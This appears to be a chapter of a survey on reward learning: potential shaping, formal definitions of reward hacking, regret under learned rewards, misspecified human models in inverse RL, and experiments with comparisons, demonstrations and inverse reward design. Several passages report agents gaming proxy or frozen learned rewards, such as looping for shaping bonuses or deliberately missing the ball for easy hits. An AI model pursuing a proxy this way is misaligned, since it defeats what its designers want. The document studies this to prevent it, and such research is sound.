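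|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Steps back and forth for 28 steps, then goes to the goal | 7 | 23 | 9 |
| Steps back and forth for all 30 steps | −3 | 12 | −3 |

With the bonus, the agent does best by stepping back and forth until it has just enough time left to reach the goal. Of its 30 steps, 16 bring it nearer and earn 16 points, while the 14 steps back incur only the usual 0.1 penalty. Even an agent that never reaches the goal earns slightly more than one that goes straight there.

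### Why a potential leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to charge for a retreat exactly what the agent would earn by undoing it. The designer does this with potential shaping, the same addition that makes demonstrations ambiguous, in which Φ(s) is the potential of state s:

F(s,a,s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

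To see why, add up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each by the time at which it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the start and end terms remain. The agent cannot change its starting state. If the task goes on forever, discounting shrinks the end term to zero. If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero.

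In the example, the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting. Both routes that reach the goal start at a potential of −2 and end at 0, so each gains 2, however much the agent wanders. The run that never arrives gains nothing, because it ends where it began. This difference does no harm here, but a large potential remaining at a deadline could change which run is best. *Reward Shaping* covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the potential may vary with time, so a designer can set it to zero in every state at the deadline.

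Klassen's version of the proof works with the value of each action. If Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s under the original reward, its value under the new one is

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The term Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. The same equation holds for the value of any fixed policy, so a policy within 0.5 of the best total under the new reward is also within 0.5 of the best total under the original. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

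With discounting, a loop can earn a positive shaping reward without increasing the total. If γ = 0.9, stepping back from distance 2 to distance 3 gives a shaping reward of −0.7 and returning gives 1.2, so the loop gains 0.38 after discounting. But the loop also delays the shaping reward for reaching the goal, which reduces its discounted value from 2 to 1.62. The total is 2 with or without the loop.

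Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the condition using cycles. An agent must not gain shaping reward by returning to where it started, so without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop must sum to zero. The slides add that the potential-based form is necessary as well as sufficient, because any shaping reward without it changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom, because the S′-redistribution that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe also leaves the optimal policy in that environment unchanged.

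### What a potential cannot supply

Shaping of this kind makes learning easier. The ideal potential of a state would be the most reward an agent could collect from there, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows that value before solving the task, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid on which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

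In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping an agent's reward with a potential leads to the same updates as adding that potential to the agent's initial value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess about which states are good, and the agent revises it as it learns. A bad guess slows learning but doesn't change which policy is optimal.

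Subgoals fit this scheme well. In another of Ng, Harada and Russell's tasks, an agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is −t·(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps required. With t fixed at 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 at the first flag and by another 8 at each flag after that. A kitchen robot could receive a bonus for soft onions in the same way. Since the potential must return to a fixed value when the meal ends, a later penalty would cancel the bonus. The robot would then have no reason to soften onions for a guest who cannot eat them, provided it also has the right reward for pleasing the guest.

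A potential is useful only when added to the original reward. Without that reward, every policy from a given start earns the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. This property makes a potential safe to add, because it can't change which policy is best, but it also means the potential adds no information about what the person wants. A potential can save training time once somebody has specified the task, but it can't replace the specification.

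### When optimising a proxy can do harm

Most signals between demonstrations and reward exist because nobody has the intended reward, so the agent optimises a proxy instead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this could make things worse. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected totals that policy π earns under two reward functions. The two are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

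J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Improving a proxy reward can never reduce the true reward if the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward produces a proxy that meets this condition, because the shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less to her. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the attic is worth 1 to her and the other two rooms together are worth 2.

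Ignoring differences in importance has similar effects. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, treating them as equal is harmless. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal weights favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, which scores 2, over cleaning the kitchen, which scores 1, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms' combined 2.5.

These cases are harmless only if the robot doesn't choose its actions at random. When the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, for example, the robot could roll a die, clean the whole house on a six, and otherwise do nothing. On average this earns a third of a point on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to her. Cleaning just the kitchen earns nothing on the proxy but is worth 1 to her. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks these two behaviours in the opposite order to their value to her.

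The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. For policies that make one random choice and stick to it, the proof follows the example and compares each policy with mixtures of the best and worst policies. Cleaning only the kitchen matches a one-in-three chance of a clean house on the true reward and a zero chance on the proxy. Any mixture in between, such as one in six, is worse than cleaning the kitchen on the true reward but better on the proxy. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if each policy matches the same mixture on both, which means that they rank all policies alike. A longer argument covers policies that make a new random choice at each step.

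Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still contain small continuous ranges of policies and the theorem applies to any such range. With a finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but the room for simplification may be small. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a designer could make two of the four deterministic policies tie, but making three tie always made all four tie.

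Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, will almost certainly be hackable with respect to a reward that captures the designer's broader values. They therefore recommend using a learned reward only as a tool for training a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

The definition is very demanding, as the paper acknowledges. It counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward even over policies that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on clean dishes and very well on what people want, but nobody needs to worry about missing that policy. The definition also treats a trivial loss the same as a catastrophic one, and showing that a proxy could be hacked does not show that an agent will hack it.

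*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard, defined relative to an existing policy called the base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. It is hackable if the optimal policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the back-and-forth example, the best policy for the naive bonus earns a true reward of 7. If the base policy goes straight to the goal, it earns 9.8, so the bonus is hackable. If the base policy wanders for 30 steps and reaches the goal at the last moment half the time, it earns 2 on average, so the bonus is not hackable and adding it is an improvement.

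The weaker definition seems closer to what a designer needs to know, though a poor base policy makes it easy to satisfy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under the conditions of its main theorem, optimising its learned reward does not leave the agent worse off than its reference policy. The stricter definition would hardly ever allow such a guarantee.

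### Low error on the data, high regret afterwards

Fluri et al. (2025) proved that a learned reward can predict the true reward accurately on its training data, yet the policy optimised for it can still have high regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward.

Suppose a robot can cook 1,000 dishes, each worth between 0 and 1 to a guest, and its training data covers all of them equally. The learned reward is exactly right for 999 dishes, none of which is worth more than 0.9. The remaining dish makes the guest ill and is worth 0, but the learned reward gives it a 1. The average error is only 0.001, and a robot that chose dishes at random would almost never cook the bad one, but a robot that always cooks the highest-scoring dish would serve it every night.

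A smaller average error would rule this out. For the robot to lose more than 0.1, the errors on the dish it picks and on the truly best dish must add up to more than 0.1. Since each dish makes up a thousandth of the data, that requires an average error above 0.0001, so keeping the error below this level ensures that the robot loses no more than 0.1. But with a million dishes the limit would be a thousand times lower, and a robot that acts over many steps has far more possible courses of action than that. If the data leaves out some dishes, even zero training error can't rule out a larger loss.

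The risk comes from optimisation, which moves the agent away from the situations in the data and towards whatever the learned reward overrates. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found failures when they reused learned rewards to train new agents from scratch. Earlier work had mostly tested a reward on the agent that trained alongside it, which is weak evidence of how well the reward would work for an agent that explores differently. A related problem occurs when a language model over-optimises a learned reward.

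These results support using signals that people give while the agent is learning. Correcting a robot or comparing its latest attempts provides data about the situations its current policy reaches, where behaviour that the learned reward overrates would soon appear. A fixed set of demonstrations may contain no bad outcomes at all. Inverse reward design is more cautious, in that the learner trusts a hand-written reward only in situations like those its designer considered.

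### Errors in the human model

In the kitchen example, the data was accurate but the learned reward was wrong in a rare case. A learner can also misinterpret accurate data about everything a person does, as the one that observed Alice putting off her paper did. Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so IRL is only useful for finding out what people want if small errors in the model lead to small errors in the reward.

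In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give one unfavourable and one favourable result on how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. They describe the reward by parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its human model. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the human model by KL divergence, which measures how differently two models assign probabilities and is zero when they agree.

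When actions vary continuously, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward parameter θ. Suppose a person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner sees her choose 0.62. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, and she is, unless her θ is almost 0, in which case she always chooses a setting very close to 0.62. If this band of settings is narrow enough, the learner's model is almost perfect overall. But the observed setting is strong evidence that θ is near 0, and because the learner's model omits this exception, it may put θ at the other end of the scale. Hong and colleagues prove that, for any dataset, it is possible to construct a person like this for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

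They consider such a person unlikely, because her quirks would have to coincide with exactly the actions in the data. The good answer excludes her by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that has become less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again later. Under this assumption,

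average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

The average on the right involves only the states the person visits and her true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the error.

A proportional bound can still be very loose. For a person who discounts the future more steeply than the learner assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

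2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ̃ the discount factor that the learner assumes and γ* the person's own. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this comes to 720. A divergence that large would allow almost any error. The formula also assumes ordinary discounting, so it does not cover Alice, whose hyperbolic discounting made her keep changing her plans.

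The experiments by Hong and colleagues were more encouraging. On three small grids, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the person. The team then trained a policy to imitate 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward improved steadily as its model moved from a near-perfect player towards this imitation.

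In each of these tests, however, the only unknown part of the reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The goal of landing was already built into the learner, so it could not make the most damaging mistakes, such as inferring the opposite of what the player wanted.

### Why small errors can be both bounded and disastrous

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their 2023 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a person may differ from each standard human model before the learner draws faulty conclusions. It treated two rewards as either equivalent or different, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, added a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank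 all policies identically and 1, its maximum, when they rank them in opposite orders. It ignores potential shaping and the scale of the reward, since neither changes which policy is best.

Let f be the learner's human model and g the person's actual way of turning rewards into behaviour. For f to be ε-robust to g, the main requirement is that R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). If the learner infers R₁ from a person whose reward is R₂, its error is then at most ε. The full definition also requires that any two rewards producing the same behaviour under f are at most ε apart, that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under f, and that f and g differ.

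Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to infer a reward within a small distance ε of the true one only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward. They also prove that no continuous human model, meaning one in which small changes to the reward cause small changes in behaviour, is robust to all small changes in behaviour. This result covers Boltzmann rationality and holds for any ε below 1, however small the changes in behaviour are. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can fail even when the person is perfectly rational, because the person's behaviour also fits rewards that rank other policies differently.

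The choice between coffee and tea shows how both papers can be right. Let θ be how much more a colleague values coffee than tea, and let β = 1. If θ is 0.01 and she is Boltzmann-rational, she picks coffee 50.25% of the time. Now suppose the tea is slightly easier to reach, so she picks coffee only 49.75% of the time. A learner that does not know the tea is easier to reach infers that θ is −0.01.

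Hong and colleagues would count this as a squared error of 0.0004. The KL divergence is about 0.00005 and c is about 0.25 for choices this close to even, so their bound is also roughly 0.0004, and it holds. Skalse and Abate's measure gives an error of 1, the largest possible, because the learner ranks coffee and tea in the wrong order.

A stronger preference reverses the comparison. If the colleague would normally pick coffee 95% of the time and the same small bias reduces this to 94.5%, the inferred θ falls from about 2.94 to 2.84. The squared error is about 0.01, 25 times larger than before, but the learner still infers that she prefers coffee, and Skalse and Abate's distance is zero.

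Neither measure is always better. If the colleague barely cares which drink she gets, bringing her tea does her almost no harm, and calling this the largest possible error exaggerates it. But a near-even split may also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, because her choices depend only on the product of β and the reward. A person with a θ of 1 and a β of 0.01 would also pick coffee 50.25% of the time. The mistake is a hundred times worse for her, and the learner cannot tell the two people apart. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between rewards, which is why they bound the error in the parameters rather than in the resulting policy's performance.

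The papers also make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate point out that this is false in most real cases. They also criticise strong log-concavity as opaque, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. Skalse and Abate's impossibility result requires the learner to consider every possible reward of a given size. Fixing the size does not exclude weak preferences, because most of a large reward can consist of potential shaping. The result does not cover a learner that already knows the player wants to land and only has to find the pad.

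Prior knowledge about the reward can therefore help the learner as much as a better human model, and an intermediate signal can provide some of that knowledge. If the colleague says she much prefers coffee, the learner can discard every θ below zero, and the position of the tea no longer matters. But interpreting the signal requires its own human model, which can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that misjudging which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic in some cases. Comparisons avoid that risk, but they are most reliable when the person has a clear preference. It will often be useful for a robot to ask about close calls, where a slight bias can reverse the answer.

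## Tests of added signals where the true reward is known

Theory can limit how much harm a faulty signal might do, but it can't predict how much to expect in an ordinary task. Researchers study this in simulated tasks and games where they know the true reward but hide it from the learner, so they can measure fidelity to that reward directly.

These tests are limited because the teacher is often a program that computes its answers from the hidden reward. Unlike a person, it never gets bored or misreads a question, and it usually behaves much as the learner's human model assumes. A good result therefore shows that the learning algorithm works if the human model is right, but not whether real people fit that model. This makes experiments that compare a simulated teacher with real people on the same task especially useful.

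### Subgoals and partial demonstrations

A person who demonstrates a whole task again to fix one mistake spends most of her time on parts the learner can already do. Pan and colleagues use subgoals to avoid this waste. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A person gives one or two full demonstrations and names the subgoals, which are states that nearly every good run passes through. If the task is to get from one room to another, the doorway is a subgoal.
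2. The agent learns an initial reward from the demonstrations. It then starts from a random position and tries to reach each subgoal in turn.
3. If the agent takes too long to reach a subgoal, the person demonstrates only that stretch. The limit is the smallest possible number of steps plus an allowance, which is 5 for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones.
4. The learner updates the reward, looking for one that favours the kinds of states in the demonstrations over those in the agent's failed attempts. The agent then tries again.

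Suppose a route takes 60 steps and two subgoals divide it into three equal stretches. If the agent gets lost only on the last stretch, a partial demonstration takes 20 steps instead of 60.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three grids with obstacles, the largest 32 squares wide, and on a simulated car park with about 5,000 combinations of position and orientation. A person chose the subgoals, but Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations. The baselines were maximum entropy IRL with demonstrations collected in advance, an interactive learner that received a full demonstration whenever it failed, and one with randomly chosen subgoals. For each method, the researchers compared how many demonstration steps it received with how many steps the trained agent took to finish a test route.

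The method generally needed fewer demonstration steps to reach the same performance. In the car park, it came close to the best possible route with less data than any baseline. But on the largest grid, it initially did slightly worse than the interactive learner without subgoals. Random subgoals worked on the smallest grid but failed on the next larger one, which suggests that a person's knowledge of the task was valuable.

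The saving over maximum entropy IRL is hard to interpret because longer training might have reduced it. Every method trained for the same number of iterations, and Pan and colleagues suggest that maximum entropy IRL did badly because it had more data to learn from and may have needed more iterations. The interactive learner without subgoals is a fairer baseline because the subgoals are the main difference.

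The learner may also confuse means with ends. Pan and colleagues argue that states that appear more often in the demonstrations typically get a higher reward, so extra demonstrations around a doorway make the doorway rewarding. This helps the agent get through, but the person doesn't value standing in doorways. The tests could not expose this problem because the agent had the same destination as in training and still had to pass through the same critical states. In a building with a second, better door, the learned reward might make the agent take a longer route through the first.

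### Comparisons of short clips

Comparisons are useful when people can judge how well a task is done but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Before 2017, researchers used comparisons to train agents on simpler tasks, sometimes by asking people to compare whole runs, which takes a lot of time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach practical for agents based on large neural networks by asking people to compare clips one to two seconds long.

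Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to maximize the reward predicted by the current reward model. A program selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or says she can't compare them. The reward model is trained to predict her answers, using the Boltzmann formula with the total predicted reward of each clip. The formula alone implies that people almost never get an easy comparison wrong, so Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The model therefore gives the wrong answer a probability of at least 5%, however obvious the choice.

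Christiano and colleagues tested learning from comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On each, they compared agents trained on people's choices between clips with agents trained on the choices of a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, and with agents trained directly on the true reward. In the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons, less than an hour of work at three to five seconds each, were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

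The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders. Real people gave 5,500 comparisons per game, which were often about as useful as 3,300 simulated ones. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, but people tended to prefer clips in which it made any progress towards passing one.

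The team also replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip. In the robotics tasks, the comparisons worked much better, even though a total seems more informative than a choice between two clips. The rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict, whereas the model could learn which of two clips was better without getting the size right. On Atari, neither kind of data was consistently better. A signal that reveals more in principle is therefore not necessarily easier for a neural network to learn from.

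Christiano and colleagues also used the method where no reward function existed. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Comparisons are meant for tasks like this, but without a true reward, people can assess the result only by watching the robot. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) describe comparisons as an established way to collect human feedback on a large scale, and note that they are also used to align large language models.

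### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

An agent that learns only from comparisons may get stuck at the start. If its random exploration always fails, every pair of clips shows two failures, and a person's choice between them reveals little. Comparisons also provide information slowly, at most a few hundred bits per hour of human work. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations to address both problems.

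The agent first imitated three to nine recorded episodes played by an expert game tester. It then practised with a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of the agent's play, while continuing to use the demonstrations. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's score. Runs used 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons, and even the largest number covered less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps.

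With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Demonstrations helped most in games that require a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, agents did better with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons without them. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. But demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the agent was partly learning to copy a tester who played relatively badly.

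The table shows average scores for the tester, an agent with a learned reward, and an agent that used the same demonstrations and learning algorithm but received the true reward. The learned reward came from 6,800 simulated comparisons and others that the program generated from the demonstrations.

| Game | Tester | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
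| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

A low score does not always mean that the learned reward is bad. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the learned reward scored less than a tenth as much as the tester, but even the agent with the true reward reached only 4,640, about a seventh of the tester's score. In Seaquest, however, the true reward led to a score about 25 times higher than the learned reward did. One reason is that the comparisons did not capture how many more points the game awards for rescuing divers than for shooting enemies. A program that always picks the higher reward gives the same answer for 10 against 11 as for 10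 against 100. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues identified this weakness in perfectly consistent comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some experiments with contractors who knew nothing about reinforcement learning. The contractors' comparisons worked better than simulated ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes, but simulated mistakes at this rate did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that the contractors' preferences differed from the games' scores. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised the character's death, which does not affect the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

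A simulated teacher that follows the score could not have revealed these problems. The results also show that "true reward" has a narrow meaning in such tests. The experiment counts any departure from the score as an error, but someone who wants the character to stay alive isn't obviously wrong about what good play is. Differing views of good play don't explain every problem, though, since nobody was trying to teach the agent to drop the ball.

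### Why the teacher has to keep answering

Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that the models overrated, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. In normal training, this behaviour would have appeared in the clips being compared, and the resulting preferences would have corrected the model.

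Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Both results fit the theory about optimising a learned reward, and are a good reason to prefer signals that people can keep supplying with little effort. In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, though noisy answers sometimes caused temporary drops in performance.

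### Labels for episodes and for single steps

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded data, which is useful when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, asked how detailed the labels on such recordings need to be. A label for a whole episode shows that the agent succeeded at some point, while labels for every time step also show when.

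The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object in a box, insert one object into another, slide an object or stack a toy banana. Two cameras provided its visual input. Each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps, and half of the episodes were available for learning the reward. The true reward was 1 when the task was complete and 0 otherwise, and the team used it to generate the labels.

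| Task | Episodes with one label each | Episodes with a label for every step |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 181 | 28 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 |

With episode labels, the learner has to guess when success began. Giving every step of a successful episode a reward of 1 and all other steps 0 treats the approach to the box as success. In the insertion and slide tasks, agents trained directly on these rewards did worse than agents that copied successful episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues instead assumed that success began after the same amount of time in every successful episode, and trained a reward model on that guess. They then improved the guess by dividing the data in half, training a model on each half and using each model to relabel the other half. A model that relabeled its own training data could just reproduce the labels it was trained on.

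Agents that copied successful episodes scored between a third and two thirds as high as agents trained with the true reward. The refined episode labels closed much of this gap, and in several cases nearly all of it. Step labels did about as well with far fewer episodes, but only when the learner also used the unlabelled recordings and assumed that every step in them had a reward of 0. This assumption is false for some steps, since some unlabelled episodes were successes, but it gave the model many examples of failure. Without the unlabelled recordings, step labels seldom did as well, even with eight times as many of them.

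Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 successful episodes, but can make up for a lack of data when there are only 20 to 50. The way they chose settings, such as the time at which success begins, weakens the first half of this conclusion. They tested how well each reward model classified individual steps in another 59 to 101 labelled episodes per task. The method that learned from episode labels therefore still relied on step labels for its settings, and these came from more episodes than the method that learned from step labels used for training. The refinement made the choice of settings matter less, so a user might manage with fewer step-labelled episodes.

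How much effort whole-episode labels save also depends on the task. Labelling every step of 28 episodes could take more than 11,000 labels, compared with 181 for whole episodes. But when the reward depends only on whether the task is complete, a person could probably mark the moment of success once per episode and let a program fill in the rest. This would not work for a reward that keeps changing, such as how smoothly a car is moving.

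How well a learned reward works also depends on the algorithm that uses it. The main experiments used an algorithm that stays close to recorded actions and favours those it estimates to be better. Another algorithm, D4PG, failed completely with one of the learned rewards, although it had worked reasonably well on two of the tasks with the true reward.

### A written reward as evidence

Besides judging or demonstrating behaviour, a person can write a proxy reward, though she may forget something important. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat this proxy as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that she was likely to choose a proxy if it led to behaviour she wanted in the environment where she designed it.

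The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map has dirt and grass but no lava, so her proxy reward contains no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the proxy literally will drive through any lava it meets on a new map. But on the training map, a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour as one without, so the proxy provides no evidence about lava and the learner's belief about it does not change.

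The robot's next move depends on how it plans. Suppose a route through the lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −2 if it isn't, and a detour is worth 5 in either case. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the route through the lava is worth 3 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes the detour. If the learner starts out 80% sure that lava is harmless, the average rises to 6 and the same robot drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine their inference with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities, but a robot this cautious might also take a detour around a harmless patch of gravel.

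Computing the learner's beliefs exactly is difficult because the learner must consider how well every other proxy the designer might have written would have worked, and evaluating each one requires solving a planning problem. One approximation samples a limited number of proxies. In another, the learner computes what the proxy makes the robot do on the training map, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies ordinary IRL. The value of β is higher when the learner considers the designer more reliable. The second approximation shows how little a proxy reward reveals under the method's assumption, since the proxy only indicates what good behaviour looks like on one map.

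*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards need not be the same as the set of proxies the designer chooses from, so the true reward can be more complicated than anything the designer could have written. The designer might choose among simple rules with two or three terms while the learner considers rewards with dozens, as long as the learner can still approximate the calculation.

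In one Lavaland example, the robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava, and the one that uses inverse reward design goes round. In another example, which tests reward hacking, two sensors always agree during training, but on a new map one reads some squares as grass and the other reads them as the target. The literal robot goes to these squares, while the robot using inverse reward design heads for a target that both sensors identify. In a harder version, the designer has no way to identify lava, and the robot has to detect from its raw sensor readings that the ground is unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach does substantially better than taking the proxy literally. However, the designer in these tests was simulated, and her proxy worked well on the training map, as the method assumes, whereas a real designer's proxy might fail even there.

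Ratner and co-authors proposed a divided form of this approach in 2018, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. She can then avoid having to find one set of numbers that works everywhere. Suppose she gives a cleaning robot a penalty of 1 for crossing a rug in the kitchen and 5 for crossing the same kind of rug in the hall. These rewards contradict each other if taken literally, but both make the robot go round the rug if the detour carries a penalty of 0.5 in the kitchen and 3 in the hall. Both are then good choices for any true rug penalty above 3. The learner can combine the proxies by multiplying their probabilities given the true reward, as it does with other independent signals. The designer still has to think of the right environments, because a rug penalty won't help with lava if none of her environments contains it.

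### Six kinds of feedback side by side

Because these studies use different tasks and algorithms, their results can't show which signal is best. Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback under the same conditions in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving tasks. For each environment, they trained expert agents on the true reward and collected 50-step clips from different stages of training, so the clips showed both good and bad behaviour. A program then generated 10,000 items of each feedback type.

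| Feedback | What the simulated teacher supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 based on the clip's total reward |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher total, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert agent |
| Correction | An expert agent's better attempt from the same starting point as the original clip |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar states and actions |
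| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each type of feedback, used it to train a new agent, and scored the agent on the true reward. In three environments, agents trained with some types of feedback matched the experts. In others, such as the Ant and Swimmer robots, the results were much worse than with the true reward. The two descriptive types generally did best, though demonstrations did better on Swimmer. Other types often equalled or beat comparisons, which challenges the usual assumption that comparisons are best.

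A description is almost a reward label, which helps explain why descriptions succeeded. The simulated teacher divided the recorded states and actions into 10,000 groups and gave the learner the average true reward of each. A person would struggle to do that for a walking robot's joint angles and speeds, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect in practice. The effort needed to provide the same number of items also differs between types of feedback. A person could make 10,000 comparisons in about 13 hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume (750 an hour), but might find it impossible to make 10,000 corrections to a robot with many joints.

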